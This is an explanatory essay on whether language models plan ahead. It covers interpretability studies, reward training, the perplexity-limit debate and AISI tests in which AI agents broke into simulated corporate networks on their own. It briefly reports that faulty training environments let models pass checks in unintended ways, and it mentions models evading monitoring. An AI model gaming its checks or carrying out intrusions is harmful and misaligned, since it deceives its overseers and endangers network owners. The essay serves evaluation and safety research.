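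These results came from a version of Gemma trained further to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On one of the tasks it failed, which required a mathematical formula, it was preparing for two different continuations, one of them wrong. It produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the wrong continuation. They concluded that instruction training refines planning but doesn't create it. The difference in scores probably exaggerates the effect of instruction training, since they had selected tasks that the instruction-trained version could solve. The base version had learned only to predict text, so next-token training can teach a model to plan over a few tokens, despite the star-graph failure.

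### How common is it?

Studies from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about how widespread implicit planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues call it a universal mechanism and report it in all 23 open models they tested, which had between one billion and 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found it only beginning to emerge in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen started with a task similar to the earlier fruit example. They gave five Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. When models had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times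 stronger greatly improved the results, even in the middle-sized models. So these models use the coming noun to choose the article, although they are still biased towards the more common "a".

Models sometimes predicted a later word without choosing the earlier words to fit it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

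The Qwen models planned much less in verse. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, the models retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line and used it to pick the last word.

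Maar and colleagues steered their models by adding the average difference between the internal states for two rhymes. This changed the end of one line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". To test whether the earlier words in a line prepare for the rhyme, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Even without the first line to rhyme with, every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have contained some information about it.

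*Where's the Plan?* helps explain the disagreement. The researchers trained probes on 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. At the line break, the probes predicted the coming rhyme word, on average eight tokens away, far better than they predicted a token eight places ahead in ordinary text. This signal was stronger in larger models. The researchers then ran a model on a line ending in "fear", copied its internal state at the line break, and put that state into a run on the same line ending in "fright" instead. If the model relied on the state at the line break, its next line should rhyme with "fear".

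In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at a single layer produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, averaged over five pairs of lines. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model. The others took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Researchers who used only probes would have credited several models with plans that the models were not using.

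Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this is weak evidence of planning because a model that only looks back at that word when it needs a rhyme would respond in the same way. When they steered at the line break, the effect was strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits the patching results. Their fill-in test is better evidence of planning, but a model could pass it by starting to prepare just a word or two before the end. In Gemma2 9B, the rhyme mainly affected words towards the end of the line, and Hanna and Ameisen found features in their largest model that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". Most likely, many models prepare a few words ahead, but far fewer choose the ending before they start the line.

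### Beyond a few words

Networks trained to play games can look further ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes earlier work that found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, represents the best moves up to three ahead, counting each player's moves separately. Other researchers found that the internal states of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, encoded the sequence of box moves needed for the solution. Training can therefore produce lookahead without a programmer building in a search. But each network plays a single game whose rules never change, so these results are weak evidence about what a language model does on an unfamiliar computer network.

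Language models usually reason in writing on longer tasks, but they could form a plan before the writing starts. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for such a plan on 12 kinds of problem. When the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, the probes did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy passed 90%. When it had to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the probes found the answer in its internal state only after it had written out the whole path or loop. On easier questions, the probes found an early hint of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching. They conclude that models plan only a short way ahead and rely on their written steps for the rest.

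The results support the conclusion about answers more than the one about plans. Someone who intends to count every digit and then check whether the total is even has a complete plan but does not know the answer. Similarly, an intruder can plan to search a machine for passwords without knowing any of them. Xu and colleagues did find strong evidence that the written reasoning helps models solve such problems, since models that had to answer immediately scored close to chance.

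Probes for future actions give a more direct measure. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports how well probes could predict the actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, when it had four to choose from. The best probe correctly predicted the next action 66% of the time, all of the next five 7.3% of the time, and all of the next seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row right about 0.1% of the time, so the model's internal state does contain some information about the longer sequence. However, random guessing is easy to beat, because an agent that often repeats the same action is fairly predictable even without a plan. The probes predicted the next action better after the model had reasoned in writing, but predicted longer sequences better before it had.

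*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined how such information affects an agent's choices. Its simplest test was a five-by-five grid with obstacles. The agent had 24 steps to reach a goal and could see only the cells next to it, so it had to remember the rest. The models often got stuck moving back and forth. The researchers trained a probe to rank the four possible moves by how close each would bring the agent to the goal, given what it had seen so far. In 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%. The researchers found a similar but smaller imbalance in a simulated online shop.

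Changing the internal state along the direction the probe used for its ranking had little effect on the agent's choices. The researchers also measured how the state naturally shifts when one option becomes more valuable than another. Adding that shift instead raised the success rate on the grid from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest.

Luo and colleagues interpret this as agents failing to act on evaluations they have already made. But they trained the probe on the correct rankings, so the probe might have computed the best move from the model's memory of the map, even if the model had never compared the moves itself. They reply that the probe also succeeded when the agent had to go around an obstacle. This shows that the probe was not just choosing the move towards the goal, but it could have used other shortcuts. On either interpretation, an agent that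 wanders in circles may already have the information it needs to do better.

### From a line of verse to an intrusion

Claude's plan for "rabbit" covered about six tokens, a tiny fraction of the length of a simulated attack. Because a rhyme is a word, researchers also know what to look for inside the network and can see whether the model writes it. An intruder's goal is a state of someone else's computers, such as access to a particular database, and many different commands could serve it. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a hidden goal like this may have no single revealing token to trace back from. They suggest starting from a broader action, such as the decision to make a particular suggestion, but say that little research has done this. An intruder also has to discover most of what the plan depends on, unlike a poet, who knows which words rhyme before starting.

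An agent may not need an internal plan that lasts for the whole attack. If it keeps a written plan and revises it along the way, it only has to plan internally as far as the next note, which even a model that plans just a short way ahead might manage.

None of these studies looked inside a model during a security task. Most used open models much smaller than those that completed AISI's simulated attacks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was about a year and a half old by the time of those attacks. Several studies found more planning in larger models, so today's strongest models may well plan further ahead, but the trend was measured on couplets and grammatical articles, so nobody can use it to estimate how far.

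Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the type of training, as well as model size, may affect whether a model plans. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still receives the correct "an" as input before it predicts the next word. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

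## 2025 and 2026: training by reward and the dispute over the label

In reward training, a model learns from whole outputs that it wrote itself, so it has to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If current agents plan, the answer affects how much of their planning next-token training can explain.

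### Two objectives

Next-token training maximises the log-probability of text that already exists. Every position has a correct answer, which is the token that the author of the document wrote there. Reward training maximises the expected score of what the model itself writes:

$$\max_\theta J(\theta), \qquad J(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y)\, R(y)$$

Here y is a complete output and R(y) is its score, often 1 if the output passes a check and 0 if it fails. No position in the output has a correct next token. With a pass/fail check, how natural the wording is affects the score only if it changes whether the output passes.

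The two objectives are closer than they look when only one output can pass. If that output is y*, then J is just the probability of y*, and the training signal is:

$$\nabla_\theta J = p_\theta(y^*)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*)$$

This is the next-token signal for y* multiplied by the model's chance of producing it. Both objectives change the model in the same direction, but if the model finds the answer once in a thousand tries, the reward signal is a thousandth as strong. Rewarding the star-graph models for a correct route would therefore not have made the difficult first step easier to learn, as long as they had to write the route immediately.

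The objectives of next-token training and reward training differ much more when a model can write out its reasoning before answering. Reward training then reinforces any reasoning that ends in the right answer, including reasoning that no person has ever written down. It requires only a way to check the result, not the text to imitate that next-token training requires.

### One update, step by step

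Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a test. It makes four attempts, and only the third passes, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 0. A common method subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score, which gives the successful attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt and lowers that of every token in the failures, in proportion to these weights.

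Suppose also that the attempts differ in one important way. The successful program checked its input first and the others did not. Checking always works, skipping the check never does, and the model currently checks 25% of the time. The simplest model of this choice has one adjustable number, the log odds z of checking, which starts at about −1.10. With a step size of 1, the update adds:

$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\,0.75 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (-0.25) \times (-0.25)\,\big] \approx 0.19$$

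The new value is about −0.91, so the model now checks 29% of the time. After 18 average updates of this kind, it would check about 90% of the time, although nobody specified that checking was the important step.

The method is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same weight. If a successful attempt included a pointless detour, the update strengthens the detour too. Over many groups of attempts, these effects tend to cancel out, while behaviors that lead to success keep getting stronger.

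The model also learns nothing when all four attempts fail, because every score then equals the average. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about 0.4% of groups of four would contain a success.

Reward training resembles planning because it reinforces early tokens based on what happened later. The training process takes that outcome into account, though, and the model might learn only a habit. An agent may always read the error log first because it expects to find the fault there, or because attempts that started this way scored well in training. The two explanations predict different behavior only when reading the log would waste time and something in the agent's context shows this.

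### Did the base model already have the ability?

To find out what reward training adds, researchers compare a reward-trained model with the base model it came from. They usually measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) made this comparison across several model families and training methods, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better when k was small, for example with a single attempt, but the base models did better when k was large.

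A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After reward training, it solves seven of them 95% of the time but never solves the other three, because training has eliminated the rare approaches that used to solve them. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to about 67%. But its pass@k can never exceed 70%, and the base model overtakes it at 12 attempts.

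The study also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the reward-trained models used. It concluded that the base model limits what reward training can achieve. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, could exceed that limit.

A high pass@k is not always evidence of ability. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Luck is a much less plausible explanation in programming, where a random program almost never passes a good test. A language model also gives nearly every possible text some probability, so saying it was "already able to produce" a solution means little without saying how many attempts it would need.

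*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training can exceed the base model's limit if it follows a curriculum, a sequence of problems suited to what the model can already do. This is plausible because reward training works by strengthening successful attempts. Suppose a task requires two skills, and a base model succeeds at each of them 1% of the time. It completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts, so reward training on that task would almost never have a success to strengthen. If training on each skill separately raises its success rate to 90%, the model completes the whole task 81% of the time, which gives further training on the whole task plenty of successes to strengthen.

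The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one becomes less useful as tasks get longer. A base model that gets each step of a 32-step task right half the time and cannot repair its errors would complete the task about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If reward training raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would complete the task about 19% of the time. Although the base model could already do every step, nobody could in practice have got it to finish the task by repeated sampling. Performance on the first few attempts also matters far more to a defender than pass@k at large k, because an intruder can't reset a network after a failed attempt.

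### What this means for next-token training

If the base model already has the ability to plan, next-token training was enough to produce it, and the argument that such training cannot teach planning is wrong. If reward training adds the ability, that argument could still be right about base models, but it would not apply to the agents people use. Either way, the argument does not show that today's agents cannot plan. Nearly all of the evidence so far is compatible with a narrower claim, that next-token training on ordinary text does not make a model plan *reliably*.

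However, distillation normally uses the ordinary next-token loss. If it can teach reasoning that the base model lacked, then the next-token objective can teach that reasoning too, given the right examples. People rarely write out their reasoning in enough detail, including the wrong turns, to provide such examples. The stronger model used in distillation also had to learn to reason somehow, and it may have done so through reward training.

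### Piper and her critics

In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper attacked the label in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She criticized a June 2025 article in *The Atlantic* in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by making statistically informed guesses about which word is likely to come next. Piper called this "highbrow misinformation", a term the philosopher Joseph Heath had used for claims about climate change that are rarely technically false but mislead readers.

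Piper's first argument was that almost all of the intelligent behaviour of today's chatbots comes from the training they receive after the base model is built. She installed the base version of GPT-2 and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented political history in which the president had resigned under fire. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of the text and continued with a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her old documents. Today's chatbots follow such instructions because of their later training.

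GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is very weak, as Piper acknowledged, so using it exaggerates the contrast. A large modern base model contains much more knowledge, though it still continues a text instead of answering it.

Piper's weakest argument is that a chatbot can write surprising text when asked, which she suggested it couldn't do if it only produced the most likely next token. A pure predictor could do this too, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for it.

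Her second argument was about what the systems do. Claude had set up GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes. In another window it was changing the code of a video game, and when the game crashed it found her screenshot of the error, worked out the cause and fixed it. This is good evidence of useful multi-step work, but it doesn't show how much of it depended on looking ahead, since an agent can learn a lot about what to do next from an error message.

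One reader of The Argument replied that Harper was right. The reader argued that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, that later training only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is already in the base model. This is the same disagreement as the pass@k dispute, since Piper credits the later training with nearly everything and the reader credits the base model.

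A reward-trained model still computes a probability for each possible next token, but it is less clear whether that number is still a prediction. In the programming example, before reward training, the model began by checking its input 25% of the time. If it learned this from human programs, the 25% was an estimate of how often people do it. After reward training the figure is 90%, though people's habits haven't changed. The number now describes what the model will do, and it is high because checking works. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes a base model, but for a reward-trained model it mostly describes the format of the output.

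Another reader agreed with Piper that the parrot theory had failed but complained that people were treating its failure as proof of the most extreme forecasts about AI. That warning applies here too, because an agent could be more than a text predictor and still be bad at planning an intrusion.

### Alexander's comparison with brains

Scott Alexander wrote *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* partly in response to Piper's commenters. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that everything rests on next-token prediction, and replied that much the same is true of people. He argued that people who use the label confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does.

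Besides the comparison with evolution, Alexander relied on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Someone who meets a tiger can best predict what they will see and feel next by knowing that tigers pounce. A child learns addition partly because it helps them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". On this theory, learning to predict gives the brain a model of the world, which it then uses for other purposes. Alexander thinks next-token training affects a language model in a similar way.

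The comparison has several problems. Predictive coding is a theory, and Alexander calls the analogy with next-token prediction close but inexact. Sensory input also differs from text. A child who reaches for a cup sees and feels the result, whereas a base model learns from records of what people did. Alexander mentions his opponents' arguments about the difference between tokens and sense-data but defers his answer. People also learn from reward and punishment, so even if brains are predictors, they may not have learned to plan by predicting.

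The last two objections still apply to a base model, but they are much weaker against a reward-trained agent, which acts, receives the results of its actions, and learns from success and failure.

Alexander's comparison with evolution is enough to support his main point without the neuroscience. But evolution produced jellyfish as well as people, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a particular language model plans.

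### What happened to the parrot

Piper ended her article by saying there was no reason for her ever to hear "stochastic parrot" again. She also pointed out that the phrase dates from a time when fine-tuning models for specific tasks was still new. But Emily Bender's argument about form and meaning concerns whether a model's text means anything to the model, so Claude's ability to repair a video game does not refute it.

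Reward training affects the premise that a language model's training data contains only linguistic form. A model that learns from whether its programs run also gets information about what those programs do. People can reasonably disagree about whether this amounts to access to meaning, but for planning, the information about consequences is what matters.

### Next-token prediction as a measure of capability

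OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using next-token prediction to measure what AI could do, at a time when critics were using the label "next-token predictor" to play it down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, argues that most other methods in AI are "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare models by their perplexity.

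Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains next-token loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.4 and "chocolate" 0.3, its loss per token, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms, about 0.94. Perplexity is the exponential of this number, about 2.6, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Raschka notes that this measures how well a model predicts tokens, not how often it completes tasks, although the two have correlated surprisingly well.

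OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. Small differences matter because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model with a log-perplexity 0.026 lower than another's gives a typical 1,000-token passage a probability about 200 billion times higher.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct token a typical probability of about one half. Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's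 post the most important thing the company had published in a while, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

### The sudden fall in 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, one year of the recent progress would have taken about seven years.

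The cause is uncertain. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up this stage of training and then fixed the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary research, and from computing power that OpenAI had not been able to use well before, would then have arrived all at once. gw does not claim to be certain, but treats this as the default unless another explanation is better. If this is right, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects catching up and may not last.

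The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. For example, recent models may train on more code, which would make them better at predicting code but not better in general. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that it made little difference whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. But he tested open models, and OpenAI's could be different.

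The flat part of the curve is more informative about planning than the steep part. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's base models hardly improved on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. In those years, the share of ordinary Blocksworld problems solved rose from about a third with GPT-4 to 98% with o1-preview, an improvement that better next-token prediction can hardly explain.

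Pachocki's word "harnessing" suggests a possible reply, that the base model already had the ability and reward training brought it out. The loss figures can't show whether this is true. One test would be to give the base model behind o1 the same Blocksworld problems, sample thousands of attempts at each, and see whether its pass@k reaches o1's score. Even if it did, o1 would be the only one of the two that people could practically use to solve the problems.

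### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

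The first is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's internal index of general capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese blog post, reports the losses.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
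| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 while the loss barely changed. Better prediction still helps, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning and also notes that falling losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

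These numbers are strong evidence that a model's skill at predicting text does not determine what the finished system can do. They do not help establish whether reward training creates abilities, because scores would also rise if training only made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress in 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each model, he used the release date and the base model's log-perplexity to predict the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that rate (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on better prediction. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out whatever the field gained when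 it first adopted reasoning training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' closed models.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z would give any text containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but would have more trouble if a company switched to predicting several tokens at once or filling in gaps, because it would then be unclear what a fair next-token score was.

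Even honest comparisons of loss per token between companies' models can mislead. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models give a passage the same probability, with a total loss of 120, the one that splits it into 120 tokens has an average loss of 1.0 and the one that splits it into 160 has an average of 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

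The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reward training. Kaplan considers this riskier because a model can learn to pass a check in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal because they think an incomplete limit is better than none and developers could extend it.

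Nobody in this exchange treats next-token prediction as a reason to expect little from AI. Pachocki thinks better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, and Kaplan thinks that measuring prediction alone would miss too much of what models can do. Neither can tell from a model's loss whether it can break into a network. Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models and their ability to evade monitoring, both of which require testing the models themselves.

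## April to December 2026: complete attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and none of them finished it. In April 2026 a model finished it for the first time. By December two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they completed. These results leave little doubt that language-model agents can carry out long attacks under test conditions. It is harder to say how much planning the attacks needed, which depends partly on how AISI built the networks.

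### The 32-step and 7-step ranges

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack goes from surveying the network to controlling all of it. The industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates a control system, and the attack on it takes 7 steps.

With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 with the same budget, so it must have wasted fewer tokens, chosen its actions better, or both.

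AISI also raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, which increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. Progress grew with the logarithm of the budget and showed no sign of levelling off. The person running the attack could get this improvement by paying for more tokens, without any particular technical skill.

A gain of 59% would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and AISI later reported an average of 16 steps at 100 million tokens. On that trend, each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about six steps, so Opus 4.6 would need almost 50 billion tokens, nearly 500 times as many, to finish every time. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far, but it suggests that finishing the range at a reasonable cost required a better model.

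Counting steps also makes the early models look closer to success than they were. The best run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The first 22 steps therefore average about 16 minutes each, and the last 10 about 48 minutes each. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole attack, so these figures are only a rough guide to difficulty.

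On Cooling Tower, the most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past the third step. This was still an improvement on earlier models, which had not reliably completed any steps.

### The first complete attacks

In April AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, the same number as the best single run by any of the seven earlier models.

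| Model | Token budget | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

If three attempts reached step 32 and the average was 22, the seven failures averaged about 18 steps. If every step carried the same risk of ending the attempt, as LeCun assumes, a 30% completion rate would mean that failed attempts averaged only about 12. So the failures probably clustered at the harder steps towards the end, where human experts would also spend most of their time. Seven failures are too few to be sure of this.

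Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came before them. Any test made of dependent steps has this drawback. A model that fails at step 3 is never tested on step 4, so a low score may come from a single obstacle.

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. The news site gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the expert-level tasks, while GPT-5.4, which had never finished The Last Ones, solved 52%. Models thus seem to have improved at long attacks and at separate tasks together, and according to gentic.news, AISI warned that both gains were coming from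 general improvements in AI.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier number of complete attacks. It also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. (The same article gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10 instead of 2.)

With only ten attempts each, chance could explain many of these differences. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons. So the change from three successes to six is weak evidence that the newer version was better at that range, and the difference between two and three for GPT-5.5 hardly matters. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, though it rests on only three runs.

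These results show that the agents could sustain a long attack, but they are only moderate evidence of planning. AISI had planted a vulnerable route through The Last Ones. A designer who plants a route guarantees that one exists, sets the size of each step, and tends to use kinds of weakness that experts already know. A model trained on many descriptions of such weaknesses could check each machine for familiar ones and move on whenever it found one. It would have to keep track of what it had learned, but it would seldom have to take a step that would only become useful much later. AISI's next range had no planted route.

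### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, describes the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Specialists considered how an attacker might approach the network and tried to close the ways in. According to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to find out whether models can find and use an attack path by themselves when nobody has planted one.

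The models had one objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. Nobody gave them a list of stages. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report these results for the three OpenAI models in the test:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
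|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. According to AISI's account, as summarised in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

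Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some coverage also contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

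Even the typical cost of $168 is low, less than an expert paid $100 an hour would earn in two hours. This figure covers only the use of the model, not what an attacker would spend on choosing a target, setting up the agent and using what it obtained.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in twelve runs in a row about one time in 20. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on the easier network in April, would do so in only about one of every two million sets of twelve runs. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore far more reliable, even though its task was harder.

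More tokens do not seem to explain the improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, while the limit for Mythos Preview in April was 100 million. If AISI counted tokens the same way in both tests, the newer model typically got through a better protected network with fewer tokens than Mythos Preview was allowed in each of its seven failures on a weaker one. Blind trial and error should have needed more tokens on the harder network.

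AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results cannot be put on the same scale. It had expected the new range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

### Hypotheses, experiments and tools

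How the models got in is more relevant to planning than how often they succeeded. According to a passage of AISI's technical report quoted by Zorz, the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this on any of its earlier ranges. It described the work as "original and experimental security research", a phrase that CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also quotes.

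An experiment usually does not advance an attack directly. Suppose an agent has two ways to continue, only one of which works, and each takes ten hours to try. If it picks one at random and tries the other after a failure, it needs 15 hours on average. If it first runs a one-hour test that shows which way works, it needs 11 hours. The test gains no access and is worth running only because it can change what the agent does next. An agent that always took the action most likely to bring immediate progress would never run it.

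Building a tool also resembles the first two moves in the Blocksworld puzzle with the red and blue blocks, because the tool helps only when the agent later uses it. Combining findings from different systems requires the agent to recognise, perhaps many hours later, that something it saw on one machine matters on another.

This behaviour fits the definition of planning better than anything in the earlier hacking tests. It also affects the argument of Kambhampati and colleagues that language models need outside systems to check their plans. The Blocksworld checker explained what was wrong with each plan, but on Zero Energy the network returned only the results of the models' actions. A model had to work out for itself how to test an idea and what each result would mean. The models still could not have succeeded without the network's responses, but people had not arranged those responses to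 guide anyone towards the goal.

Alternatively, the Astra models may have learned from reward training to run tests as a general habit, like the agent that always reads the error log first, without expecting a particular result from any one test. In that case they would also run tests whose results could not change what they did next, which a model that plans would skip.

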